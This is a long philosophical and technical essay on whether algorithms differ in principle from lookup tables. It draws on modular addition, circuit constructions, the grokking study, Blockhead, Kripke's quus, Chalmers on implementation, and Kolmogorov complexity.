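# Is the Distinction Between a General Algorithm and a Lookup Table Principled?

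## Algorithms, tables and the problem of finite inputs

An algorithm is, roughly, an explicit step-by-step procedure for answering a question or solving a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* gives the grade-school methods for addition, multiplication and division as examples. A lookup table stores the output for each input in a separate entry, which a person or a machine reads. A pupil who knows the times tables by heart and a pupil who can do long multiplication will both answer 7 × 8 correctly, but most people would say they are doing different things. The difference is hard to state because, on any finite set of inputs, a large enough table gives the same answers as any algorithm.

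The problem comes up in several fields. Philosophers of mind argue about whether a machine that only looked up its replies could think (the usual example is Ned Block's imaginary machine, Blockhead). Computer scientists have tried to define when two programs express the same algorithm. Neural network researchers ask whether a network has learned a rule or stored many answers. A *general algorithm*, in the strict sense, is one fixed procedure that gives the right output for every input of a task, however large, given enough time and memory.

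### Functions and procedures

A mathematical function specifies only which output goes with each input, while a procedure is a way of getting from the input to the output. *Algorithms for Neural Networks* (Morrison, 2024) gives three ways to compute the function that sends 1 to 4, 2 to 6, 3 to 8 and 4 to 10. One doubles the input and then adds two, which gives 2x+2. Another adds one and then doubles, which gives 2(x+1). The third memorizes the four outputs. The two formulas agree on every number, but the memorized list has outputs only for 1 through 4.

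In set theory, a function is a set of input-output pairs, so two functions with the same pairs are the same function. The lambda calculus, a notation for functions, treats them as rules instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) compares x+1 with (x+2)−1, which give the same value in every possible circumstance but seem to be different rules. No test of outputs could distinguish them. The same is sometimes true of a table and an algorithm, but a table usually covers only a limited range of inputs, and outside that range the outputs differ.

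### Addition modulo 113

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. Counting past 112 returns to 0, so 60 + 70 comes to 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. A programmer can store the answer to each pair in a table, which takes up about 11 kilobytes at seven bits per answer. The programmer can also write a procedure that adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more. Both methods give the same answer for every pair.

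It is also easy to combine calculation and lookup in one program. The program might add the two numbers in the ordinary way and then look up the sum, which lies between 0 and 224, in a list of 225 remainders.

### Why some table matches every machine

Any function with finitely many inputs has a table, which can be made by writing down each input with its output beside it. *Syntactic sugar, and computing every function* (2019), a chapter of the textbook *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science*, shows that a very simple machine, a circuit built entirely from NAND gates, can use such a table. A NAND gate takes two bits and outputs 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise.

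Suppose the input has n bits and the output has one. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs, so the circuit stores 2ⁿ answers. The first bit of the input selects one half of the answers, the next bit selects one half of that half, and so on until a single answer remains. Each two-way choice takes four gates, and the circuit needs fewer than 2ⁿ such choices. This construction works for any function from n bits to one bit. For outputs of several bits, one repeats it for each bit.

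The halving routine is itself a general algorithm, since it works for a table of any size. A lookup table in use always consists of stored answers plus a procedure for reading them. So both sides of the contrast involve an algorithm, and they differ in how much they rely on stored answers.

Lookup tables can do a great deal of computation, but they can require many gates. For addition modulo 113, the input has 14 bits, and the textbook construction uses about 82,000 gates for each of the seven output bits, or some 570,000 altogether. An ordinary adder needs nine gates per bit, so two adders with a two-way choice for each output bit can compute the answer with fewer than 200 gates. The chapter treats this kind of saving as interesting and the existence of a table as unsurprising. Not every function allows such a saving, and the next chapter of Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science (2019)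 proves that some functions need a number of gates that grows exponentially with the length of the input.

A circuit also has a fixed number of input wires, so each length of number needs its own circuit for adding one. Physical computers are limited too, because their memory is finite. The Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has unlimited memory. A computer with b bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵇ internal states, so a table listing the next state and the output for every combination of state and incoming signal would reproduce its behaviour exactly. The definition of a general algorithm therefore relies heavily on the condition "given enough time and memory". Saying that a laptop runs the general algorithm for long multiplication implies something about what it would do if it had more memory.

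### Neural networks

A neural network is a set of connected nodes, or neurons, each of which holds a number. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from other neurons by the weight of that connection, adds the results and applies a fixed formula to the total. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network's outputs on a set of examples move closer to the right ones. Held-out data are examples that researchers keep out of training and use for testing. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, takes in a row of tokens (words, parts of words or other symbols), and its layers combine information from different positions in the row.

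None of this makes a neural network a lookup table or an algorithm. Piccinini's *Some Neural Networks Compute, Others Don't* points out that an ordinary digital computer is itself a very large network of logic gates. But nobody writes a neural network's weights by hand, so there is no program text that shows what procedure it follows.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113. It had one layer with 512 neurons, and they trained it on about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs (30%) and held out the rest. Based on the published dimensions, the network had over 200,000 weights, many times the number of entries in the full table, so it had enough room to store every answer. Its accuracy on the held-out pairs eventually rose to nearly 100%, in the late jump that researchers call grokking.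 It could not have done this by storing only the training examples. Still, a table with 12,769 entries would match the finished network on every input it can take, since its input has one slot for each number from 0 to 112 and cannot represent any other number.

The same equivalence holds for language models, although the table is far too large to build and exists only as a mathematical object. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) describes a language model as a finite-state Markov chain, a system that moves among a fixed set of states with fixed probabilities. Each state is a possible text in the model's window, and the table's entry for it lists the probabilities for the next token. A vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens give about Tᴷ states. With 50,000 tokens and a window of only 1,000, that number has about 4,700 digits. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) argues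 that the effective number is much smaller, because only a few words can sensibly follow a given word. But even if only ten could, the number of states for the same window would have about a thousand digits.

Morrison considers three proposals for what determines which procedure a network uses, if its outputs on the available inputs cannot settle the question. On the standard proposal, a network implements an algorithm when it has parts that correspond to the algorithm's steps, so a network that implements 2(x+1) must have an intermediate part for x+1. Morrison objects that researchers have found such parts for only a handful of tasks. Another proposal considers only inputs and outputs, including how the network generalizes to new inputs, so it can never distinguish 2x+2 from 2(x+1).

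Morrison suggests looking at which mappings the network learns quickly afterwards. If it computes 2x+2, switching to 4x+2 takes one change and switching to 4x+4 takes two. If it computes 2(x+1), switching to 4x+4 takes one change and switching to 4x+2 takes two. A network that had memorized four separate outputs would have to change all four in either case, so it would have no head start on either mapping. Morrison trained two small networks of identical design, with different starting weights, on 2x+2. One was then faster at learning mappings like 4x+4, and the other at learning mappings like 4x+2. Two toy networks are weak evidence, and this interpretation depends on accepting that learning speed measures the number of changes to an algorithm, which Morrison offers as a definition. The result at least suggests that observation can distinguish between procedures that compute the same function.

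### Three hard cases

When a task has finitely many inputs, the definition of a general algorithm does not distinguish an algorithm from a complete lookup table. The full table for addition modulo 113 meets the definition as written, because it is one fixed procedure that gives the right output for every input, up to 112 + 112. To exclude the table, one must either enlarge the task, for example to every modulus, or consider how the answers are produced.

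Compression raises a different problem. A compressed table is a lookup table stored in fewer bits, from which every original entry can still be recovered. Since a + b equals b + a, the 12,769 entries in the table for addition modulo 113 shrink to 6,441 if the program first puts the smaller number in front. The result still seems like a table. But each row of the full table is also the row above it shifted by one place, so the program only needs to store the top row, the numbers 0 to 112 in order, with an instruction: for row a and column b, start at position a, count b places along, and go back to the beginning after 112. This recovers every original entry, and it is also a good description of how to add modulo 113. Either the table became an algorithm at some point during the compression, or the full table was already an algorithm, written at unnecessary length.

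The hardest case for anyone studying trained systems is a procedure that is right only on the training support, meaning the set of inputs that training could have presented. For addition modulo 113, one such procedure is "add, then subtract 113 if the sum reaches 113". Given 200 and 200, it returns 287 instead of 61, because one subtraction is not enough. Replacing "if" with "for as long as" makes it work for all whole numbers from zero up. The two versions give identical answers on pairs of numbers below 113, so training data from that range cannot distinguish them by their answers. The faulty version is not a lookup table, since it computes its answers in steps and stores no list of them, but it still fails outside that range.

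### What "principled" could mean

Someone who calls the distinction principled may mean that every procedure falls on one side or the other of a sharp boundary. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, give good reason to doubt that. One of their examples starts with a program that works through a tree of 63 yes-or-no questions, in which each answer determines the next question, so any run asks only six. Another program asks all 63 questions at once and looks up the result in a single table of 2⁶³ rows, about nine billion billion. Between them are programs that ask the first k questions together, use a table of 2ᵏ rows to find where in the tree the answers lead, and continue from there one question at a time. Going from k to k+1 looks like a minor change in implementation, but 62 such changes turn the stepwise program into the giant table.

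This is the old puzzle of the heap that loses one grain of sand at a time. It shows that nobody can point to the step where the table replaces the algorithm. The two ends still differ, just as a heap differs from a single grain, and one can still stipulate a boundary between them. Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* defines an algorithm as a class of programs that are essentially the same. It describes two extremes, one in which no two programs count as the same and one in which all programs that perform the same operation do. But according to Blass and colleagues, Yanofsky also grants that whether two programs are the same is subjective.

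A weaker claim is that the difference is real but comes in degrees. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) takes this position for functions on bit strings of fixed length, which is the finite case. It assumes that relations between programs can capture "the same algorithm" to some degree. Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, goes further and defines a distance between programs. A chain of automatic rewriters turns one program into the other, and no rewriter ever changes what any program computes. Each chain is rated by the complexity of its most complex rewriter, and the distance is the lowest rating any chain achieves.

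Doubrovinski proves that for any computable function and any bound, there are two programs for that function that lie further apart than the bound. For functions defined on infinitely many inputs, no computer program can estimate these distances even roughly. So a difference of degree may be real even if no one can measure it in general. The distance also has no direction, so it does not show which of two distant programs is more like a table.

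On the last reading, the distinction depends on a purpose, and Blass and colleagues take the same view of whether two algorithms are the same. Suppose program P uses the output of program Q. One version runs Q once and stores the result, which is fast but takes a lot of memory. Another stores nothing and reruns Q each time P needs a character of its output, which is slow but takes very little memory. These are two different algorithms if time or memory is tight, and otherwise the difference is an implementation detail. The choice between a table and a calculation is much like this, since it is also a choice between storing answers and recomputing them.

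The distinction can depend on a purpose without being arbitrary. A programmer who will only ever add numbers below 113, modulo 113, on a machine with memory to spare can use the table instead of the procedure and lose nothing, but one who expects the modulus to change cannot. Once the purpose is fixed, whether the table can replace the procedure is a fact about the two programs.

There are three main candidate criteria for distinguishing an algorithm from a lookup table. The first is short description, by which a procedure is an algorithm to the extent that it is shorter than the list of answers it replaces. The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that produces a given object. The second is counterfactual coverage, the range of inputs and changed conditions, actual or not, on which a procedure would still be right. The third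 is extrapolation, which means giving right outputs on inputs beyond the range seen in training, and is the easiest of the three to test in a laboratory.

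## Thought experiments: complete tables and untested inputs

Philosophers have discussed counterfactual coverage more than the other two criteria, mostly by imagining machines and rules that nobody would build or use. The two most discussed examples are a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies and a deviant form of addition called "quus".

### A machine that looks up its replies

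In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy objected in 1956 that a machine could in principle pass with a simple design and an enormous table of replies, one for each course the conversation might have taken so far. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), turned this idea into a full argument. Other philosophers later named the machine Blockhead.

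Block's target is the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, as opposed to being clever. He states the view in its most defensible form. Because it refers to a capacity, a paralysed person or someone playing dumb still counts as intelligent. He also lets his opponents assume that they can define "sensible" without mentioning intelligence. The argument then runs as follows:

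1. A person can type only so many sentences in an hour, so there are finitely many possible hour-long typed conversations.
2. A large team with unlimited time could list every conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. A simple machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.
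4. The machine can therefore reply sensibly for an hour, whatever the judge types.
5. All it does is search and copy, and Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".
6. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

The argument depends mostly on step 5, which is an intuition. Block says that the machine's processing lacks the necessary "richness", which may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and he admits that he cannot say much more. He thinks he does not need to, because we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips are alive without having a better one. This is a fair reply to his opponents, but it means that Blockhead is a clear example of a lookup table that does not give us a criterion for recognizing others.

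### Objections to Blockhead

The most obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. Block takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 such sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, which a single consistent counterexample would refute. He also suggests saving space by storing conversations with the same opening as branches of one tree, and by limiting the judge to Basic English, which has 850 words, though he says these methods only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

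The reply succeeds against a claim about concepts, but it does not help determine what a real machine is doing. A real machine that converses well for an hour on any subject cannot be using a complete table, because the table would be too large to fit in it. Scott Aaronson later developed this point into his own argument.

Another objection is that Block's reasoning would apply to every machine, since people design them all. Block answers that designers might build in general methods of learning and problem solving, and the resulting intelligence would belong to the machine. If his table produces a clever pun, however, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of that pun for that conversation. But he adds in a note that an identical machine produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent. So his verdict depends on how elementary the processing is, not on whose intelligence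 went into the table.

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows this. This position is hard to hold within Block's set-up, which stipulates that the machine's replies are sensible throughout the hour-long test. Any revealing difference would probably have to appear after the test ends or in circumstances the programmers left out.

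A critic can object to the one-hour limit and say that the test should have no fixed length, since the table would eventually run out. Block replies that no person could pass a test lasting five hundred years either. The critic can then borrow the distinction between competence and performance from linguistics. Noam Chomsky and others hold that people can understand sentences of any length if one sets aside limits such as memory, boredom and death. Without those limits, a person could presumably converse forever, but the table would still run out.

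Block accepts this, but observes that describing the idealized person requires separating the mechanisms for language from those for memory and motivation, which a purely behavioural theory cannot do. The phrase "given enough time and memory" in the definition of a general algorithm likewise makes sense only if one can say which part of a system is the procedure and which part is the memory. This is easy for a program that adds two numbers and subtracts 113, and more memory lets the same program handle longer numbers. Adding memory to a lookup table only adds blank entries, and someone has to work out what goes in them.

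Block also describes a machine that stores no replies. It calculates the path of every particle in a person's body and uses the result to control a robot, which behaves exactly as the person would. He suspects that this machine is not intelligent either, though he says his argument is incomplete. If he is right, a system can compute everything it does and still lack intelligence. Whether a system thinks is a separate question from whether it uses a table, and both have clear answers for Blockhead only because it is such an extreme case.

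### Quus

Block's machine gives the same replies as an intelligent speaker but produces them differently. Saul Kripke raised a different problem in his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, that a person's answers may not even determine which function the person is computing.

Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A sceptic says that the answer should have been 5, because by "plus" the person has always meant another function, quus:

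- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Plus and quus agree on all 3,249 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, so no record of past sums can show which function the person meant. The sceptic asks whether any fact about the person made "plus" stand for addition. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, the sceptic does not doubt the person's memory or arithmetic, and agrees that adding 68 and 57 gives 125.

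The sceptic can raise the same doubt if we answer that the person learned a general instruction, such as "count out one heap, count out another, then count them together". The person has also applied the words of that instruction only a limited number of times, so the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way as "plus".

The problem arises even when the number of possible inputs is finite. Nanda and colleagues held out about 8,939 pairs when they trained their network on addition modulo 113. Each of those pairs could have any of 113 answers, so the number of functions that fit the training examples perfectly has more than 18,000 digits, and only one of those functions is addition modulo 113.

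A short program can compute quus for numbers of any size, so that program is a general algorithm for a strange task rather than a lookup table. Kripke's example shows that a finite set of answers does not determine which function is being computed. Even if the complete function were known, it would not determine the procedure used to compute it, as Blockhead shows. A researcher who wants to know what a trained network has learned faces both problems.

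### Dispositions and error

A common reply to the sceptic appeals to dispositions. Even if nobody has ever asked this person for 68 + 57, it is a fact that the person would answer 125. On this view, to mean addition by "plus" is to be disposed to answer with the sum. This rules out quus as Kripke first defined it. It also adds much more evidence, since a person is disposed to answer many more questions than anyone will ever ask.

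But dispositions are also finite. Nobody is disposed to add numbers so long that a person would die before reading them to the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) quotes Kripke's response, which redefines quus to agree with addition for every pair of numbers small enough for the person to be disposed to add, and to give 5 for all larger pairs. The person's dispositions fit this function and addition equally well.

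The theory also has trouble explaining mistakes. If what people mean is whatever they are disposed to answer, a person who always forgets to carry in certain sums is correctly computing a different function, not making a mistake. To count this as a mistake, the theory has to exclude some dispositions, and it needs a reason for excluding those and not others.

Defenders usually say that the relevant dispositions are those a person would have under ideal conditions, with unlimited time and memory and no lapses of attention. Kripke replies that nobody knows what people would say if their brains were greatly enlarged. Stipulating that the enlarged brain still follows the addition rule assumes what the theory was supposed to explain. Defenders can respond that physicists use the ideal gas laws without being able to say in detail what would happen if a real gas became ideal. This is a reasonable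 answer about finite lifespans, but it is less helpful about error, because one must already know the right answer to call a regular slip a lapse. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, treats as settled that past use cannot fix meaning, and describes Kripke's rejection of dispositions as the much more controversial step.

The same problem applies to machines. Kripke objects to the suggestion that an adding machine embodies the addition function, because machines are finite and can break down. What counts as a breakdown depends on what the designer intended. A device that adds two numbers below 113 and never subtracts 113 from the sum could be a broken adder modulo 113 or an ordinary adder in perfect condition, and an engineer could examine every part without finding out which.

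This difficulty is manageable when comparing tables and algorithms, because someone has usually specified the task and which outputs are right. One can then ask how wide a range of inputs a device would handle correctly, without settling what the device "means".

### Three kinds of change

Under the criterion of counterfactual coverage, a procedure is more like an algorithm the more inputs and changed conditions it would still handle correctly. How well this criterion works depends on what one changes.

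Suppose first that the input is new but still within the task's domain. A table that contains only the training examples fails, because it has no entry for any other input. A complete table would give the right answer even to inputs that nobody ever enters, just as Blockhead would have replied sensibly to remarks that the judge never made. So success on unseen inputs is evidence against a partial table, but it doesn't distinguish a complete table from an algorithm.

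Inputs beyond the domain are harder for a table. A table for the numbers 0 to 112 has no row for 113, and Blockhead has nothing to say when the hour is over. A program that subtracts 113 for as long as the sum is too large keeps working. This is probably the clearest difference between the two, but there are exceptions in both directions:

- A program that subtracts 113 only once fails on large inputs although it stores no answers.
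- A program can reduce each number below 113 by repeated subtraction and then read the answer from the complete table. It works for all whole numbers and still contains 12,769 stored answers.

Block imagines a table with no limit, where programmers keep adding to the conversations while the machine runs, without ever seeing what the judge types. This machine has no fixed program, so it is not a general algorithm as defined here. But it shows that unlimited coverage alone does not rule out lookup.

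The remaining option is to change the mechanism instead of the inputs. In the complete table for addition modulo 113, altering one entry changes one output out of 12,769. In the program that adds two numbers and subtracts 113 if necessary, deleting the subtraction makes the output 113 too high for every pair whose sum reaches 113. This affects 6,328 pairs, almost half of the total. The damage to the program is systematic because thousands of answers depend on the same subtraction, whereas each table entry affects only its own answer.

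Morrison's proposal to look at what a network can quickly relearn relies on the same fact, because one change to a shared step alters many outputs at once.

### Damage to a compressed table

The contrast is less sharp for compressed tables. In the version that puts the smaller number first, most entries are used for two pairs, so altering one changes two outputs. In the version that stores only the top row, every entry is used for 113 pairs.

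| Program | Change | Outputs changed, of 12,769 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete table | Alter one entry | 1 |
| Table with the smaller number first | Alter one entry | 1 or 2 |
| Ordinary addition, then a list of 225 remainders | Alter one remainder | 1 to 113 |
| Single stored row | Alter one entry | 113 |
| Add, then subtract 113 if the sum reaches 113 | Subtract only if the sum exceeds 113 | 112 |
| Add, then subtract 113 if the sum reaches 113 | Delete the subtraction | 6,328 |
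| Complete table | Ignore the highest binary digit of the first number when finding the row | 5,537 |

Some of these results fit the criterion poorly. A small fault in the algorithm affects 112 outputs, one fewer than a single wrong entry affects in the one-row table. The complete table can also fail systematically, because the procedure for reading it is itself an algorithm. If the part that finds the row ignores the highest binary digit of the first number, it treats 64 as 0, 65 as 1 and so on, and all 49 rows from 64 to 112 give wrong answers.

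The test applies more naturally to parts of a system than to whole systems. A part behaves like a table entry if it serves one input and like a step in an algorithm if it serves thousands. As one compresses the table, each remaining entry serves more inputs, and the effect of damage changes gradually.

The number of changed outputs can also be misleading evidence of a shared calculation. General-purpose compression software can shrink a table without relying on the rules of arithmetic, and a single wrong bit in the compressed file may garble much of what follows it. The wrong answers would have no arithmetical pattern, whereas one short sentence describes all 6,328 of the algorithm's errors. A pattern in the errors is therefore better evidence than their number. But even a device that calculates every answer may show no such pattern. If an engineer installs three copies of an adder and has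 them vote, destroying one copy changes no answers.

### What it takes to implement a procedure

These tests all assume that there is a fact about which procedure a physical device carries out. Hilary Putnam challenged this assumption in 1988 by arguing that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. If the same were true of procedures in general, it would be pointless to ask whether a calculator adds or looks up its answers, because every ordinary object, even a rock, would do both.

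Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, illustrates Putnam's construction with a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, so we can name its condition in each of the seven minutes separately. If "A" stands for its condition in the first, third, fifth or seventh minute, and "B" for its condition in the second, fourth or sixth, then the rock passes through ABABABA, as the automaton requires.

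Chalmers objects that the labels only record what happened. A system implements an automaton only if it would move from state A to state B however it came to be in A. The rock fails this requirement because a slight change in its surroundings could have sent it into some other condition. The system must also have the right transitions for states that never occur during a particular run. Putnam's labelling leaves those out, like a lookup table with entries only for questions already asked.

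This requirement does not exclude lookup tables, because a complete table supports counterfactuals about its answers. Chalmers finds a more surprising result for automata with inputs. Suppose one device outputs 0 for every number it receives, while another computes whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the first device is given a recorder that keeps every input and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it, each history of inputs leaves it in a different physical state. We can label each of those states with the state the prime-testing automaton would have reached after the same inputs. All the required counterfactuals are then true, so the first device counts as testing for primes by this standard.

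A giant lookup table arranged as a tree is similar, because each branch corresponds to one history of inputs. Chalmers says the result may therefore imply that such a table implements every automaton with the same behaviour. He is unsure because the required transitions fail at the outer edge of a finite tree, but he asks whether a person with a finite lifetime has the same problem.

Chalmers's solution is to require more internal structure. In a *combinatorial-state automaton*, each overall state consists of several parts, and rules specify how each part's next condition depends on the others. A physical system implements the automaton only if it has a separate region for each part and those regions affect one another in the specified way. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, Chalmers (2012) calculates that an automaton with 1,000 parts, each with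 ten possible conditions, imposes at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ constraints on which state would follow which.

The program that does addition modulo 113 by adding and then subtracting has a place that holds the sum before the subtraction. If someone sets that place to 150, the program will output 37, whatever two numbers it started with. A complete table has no such place, so nothing in it corresponds to this counterfactual, and on Chalmers's account it does not implement the program. It does implement a different computation, in which it finds a row and a column and copies out the entry. The two devices compute the same function, but an investigator who can intervene on their parts can tell them apart.

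This is the strongest version of counterfactual coverage, because it includes conditions inside the mechanism and does not depend on the range of inputs. But to apply it, an investigator must have a particular procedure in mind and know where in the device to look for the procedure's parts.

Chalmers admits that his account still allows some false implementations. The recorder trick still works if every part of a system records the previous state of every other part. Such a system is logically possible but unrealistic, since even with only three parts it would grow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger in 100 steps. He suggests excluding it with a "uniformity" clause, which requires a single causal mechanism behind each transition instead of a long list of special cases, but he leaves the details open. This clause is very close to the distinction between an algorithm and a table. In the adding program,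 one subtraction handles 6,328 pairs, while in the complete table each of those pairs has its own entry. If Chalmers needs the clause, his theory of implementation cannot explain the distinction, because the theory partly relies on that distinction.

Other philosophers doubt that unused possibilities should matter at all. Tim Maudlin asked in 1989 whether blocking a connection that is currently doing nothing could change what a system consciously experiences. *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop's rejoinder to Chalmers, defends Putnam's line of thought. This doubt may be a serious problem for theories that explain consciousness by computation, but it is much less of a problem for deciding which procedure a device follows. If someone disconnects the subtraction while the device is adding 2 and 3, the answer is still 5, but the device can no longer add modulo 113.

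## Mathematical results on program length

Program length also reflects the difference between a step shared across inputs and a separate entry for each input. If a program much shorter than a table can produce every answer in it, the answers follow some pattern. Otherwise, the only option is to store them.

### Kolmogorov complexity

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at the idea now called Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of bits. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of 10,000 ones in a row, which a one-line loop can print. The digits of π look random, but a short program can print those too. For a string with no pattern, the shortest program is roughly the word "print" followed by the string.

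To apply this to a function, one lists its answers in a fixed order of inputs. A yes-or-no function of n bits has a table of 2ⁿ bits, or 1,048,576 bits for n = 20. For addition modulo 113, each answer has 113 possible values and takes about 6.82 bits if packed tightly, so the 12,769 answers take about 87,000 bits. A Python loop that prints all of them takes about 60 characters, or 480 bits.

The compressed tables described earlier lie between these two figures. The lengths below leave out the code that reads the stored answers.

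| Way of storing addition modulo 113 | Approximate length in bits |
|---|---|
| Complete table | 87,000 |
| Table with the smaller number first | 44,000 |
| List of 225 remainders, used after ordinary addition | 1,500 |
| Single stored row | 770 |
| The Python expression (a+b)%113, where % takes the remainder | 72 |

Kolmogorov complexity is a property of the list of answers, not of the device that gives them. The complete table and the adding program give the same answers, so the complexity is the same for both. A low value shows that a short rule exists, but a device might still store every answer separately. Learning about the device requires comparing the length of its own program with the length of the list.

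### Why most functions have no short program

There are fewer than 2ᵐ strings of bits shorter than m bits, and each program prints at most one table. So among N-bit tables, fewer than one in 2ᵏ has a program more than k bits shorter than the table. A yes-or-no function of 20 bits has a table of 1,048,576 bits. Fewer than one in a million of these functions has a program more than 20 bits shorter than its table, and fewer than one in 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵ has a program at least one per cent shorter.

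Grünwald and Vitányi point out that no lossless compression method can make most strings much shorter. Nearly all functions therefore have no description much shorter than their lookup table. Functions that people have names for, such as addition, are rare exceptions.

Showing that a particular table has no short program is much harder. No computer program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. If one could, a short program could use it to search for the first string with a complexity of at least a billion bits and print that string. The short program would then describe the string in far fewer than a billion bits, which contradicts the string's complexity. Chaitin proved a related limit. For any given formal system, there is a length above which nobody can use the system to prove a lower bound on a specific string's complexity. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy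 to Epiplexity*, note that this length is often no more than a few thousand bits.

In practice, therefore, finding a short program that produces a table proves that the table is compressible, but failing to find one does not prove that it is incompressible. Ordinary file-compression software often finds such a program.

### Harwood's lower bound

Alfred Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, calculates how many correct answers would show that a program is not just reading from a table, when an investigator knows the program's length in bits but cannot read its code.

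Harwood counts a program as a lookup table if it stores some representation of every input and output and searches through them. A table with r rows has m = 2r cells. The designer may save space by replacing each string with a codeword, using short codewords for strings that appear often. The codewords cannot all be short, because a reader must be able to tell where one stops and the next begins. By the Kraft–McMillan inequality, this requires that the sum of 2⁻ˡ over all codewords be at most 1, where l is the codeword's length in bits. A one-bit codeword uses half of that total and a three-bit codeword uses an eighth.

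If string i appears in nᵢ cells, the smallest total comes from giving it a codeword of log₂(m/nᵢ) bits. The minimum size of the table is then

L = Σ nᵢ log₂(m/nᵢ) = m × H,

where H is the entropy of the contents, meaning the average number of bits it takes to specify what is in a randomly chosen cell. For example, take a table with four different inputs that all have the same output. The output fills four of the eight cells and gets a one-bit codeword, and each input gets three bits. The total is 4 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 16 bits, or eight cells at two bits each.

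Harwood's main example is a box with a million-bit program that seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string it receives. If all the test inputs and outputs are different, a lookup table needs at least m log₂ m bits, where m is the total number of inputs and outputs. This minimum reaches a million bits when m is about 63,000, so about 31,500 correct answers rule out a table. Harwood acknowledges that these answers do not prove the box would always add a thousand zeros, since it might compute another function that agrees on the tests.

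The bound depends on which table formats are allowed. Harwood's tables store their inputs, but many real tables do not, because the position of an answer shows which input it belongs to. For addition modulo 113, the formula gives a minimum of about 287,000 bits, but storing only the answers, in order, takes 87,000. A box with 100,000 bits could therefore contain the complete table, even though the formula implies that it could not. Counting only the outputs fixes this and roughly doubles the number of tests in the thousand-zeros example.

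Harwood also leaves out the programs that encode and decode the strings. The bound still holds, because a real table would need these programs and would therefore be larger. But leaving them out also means that the decoder can do a lot of computation that goes unexamined. In the example, each codeword has about 16 bits, and some stand for strings of more than a thousand characters. If the decoder produces those strings by adding a thousand zeros, the supposed table is still doing the calculation, in its decoder.

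A commenter on the post made a general version of this objection, that calculating a function is just a very good way to compress its table. Harwood replies that in a table, even a compressed one, one can point to the row for a particular input. By that test, the single stored row for addition modulo 113 is not a table, because each entry serves 113 pairs. This seems right, but the test also excludes the version that puts the smaller number first, because 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 share an entry. Most people would still call that version a table. Harwood also grants that little distinction remains when a table covers every possible input.

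Hybrid programs limit the result further. A program can compute (x mod 10)² for any whole number by finding the remainder and then looking up its square in a list of ten. Harwood counts this as really computing the function, because the program has a fixed length and works for every input. Harwood agrees that ruling out a table anywhere inside a program requires using the number of distinct outputs. Addition modulo 113 has only 113 distinct outputs, and a list of them takes up about 770 bits, so almost any real program for it is long enough to contain such a table.

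The bound does not help with the small network that Nanda and colleagues trained, because that network had room to store every answer. The number of weights can also understate how much a network can store. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* that a single weight, written to enough digits, could in principle encode an entire body of training text.

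### The choice of language

The Python expression for addition modulo 113 is short partly because Python has a symbol for remainders. The length of the shortest program depends on the language, but for any two general-purpose languages, there is a constant C such that any string's complexities in the two languages differ by at most C bits. C is at most about the length of a translator from one language to the other, because one can put the translator in front of any program.

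The constant C is negligible for a long enough string, but for a single finite table it can be larger than everything else. For any random table of a yes-or-no function of 20 bits, one can invent a language in which the one-bit program "0" prints that table and every other program is a "1" followed by ordinary Python. The random table then has a complexity of one bit, and everything else is just one bit more complex than before. Grünwald and Vitányi accept this consequence and say that a statement of the exact complexity of one particular string is not very meaningful.

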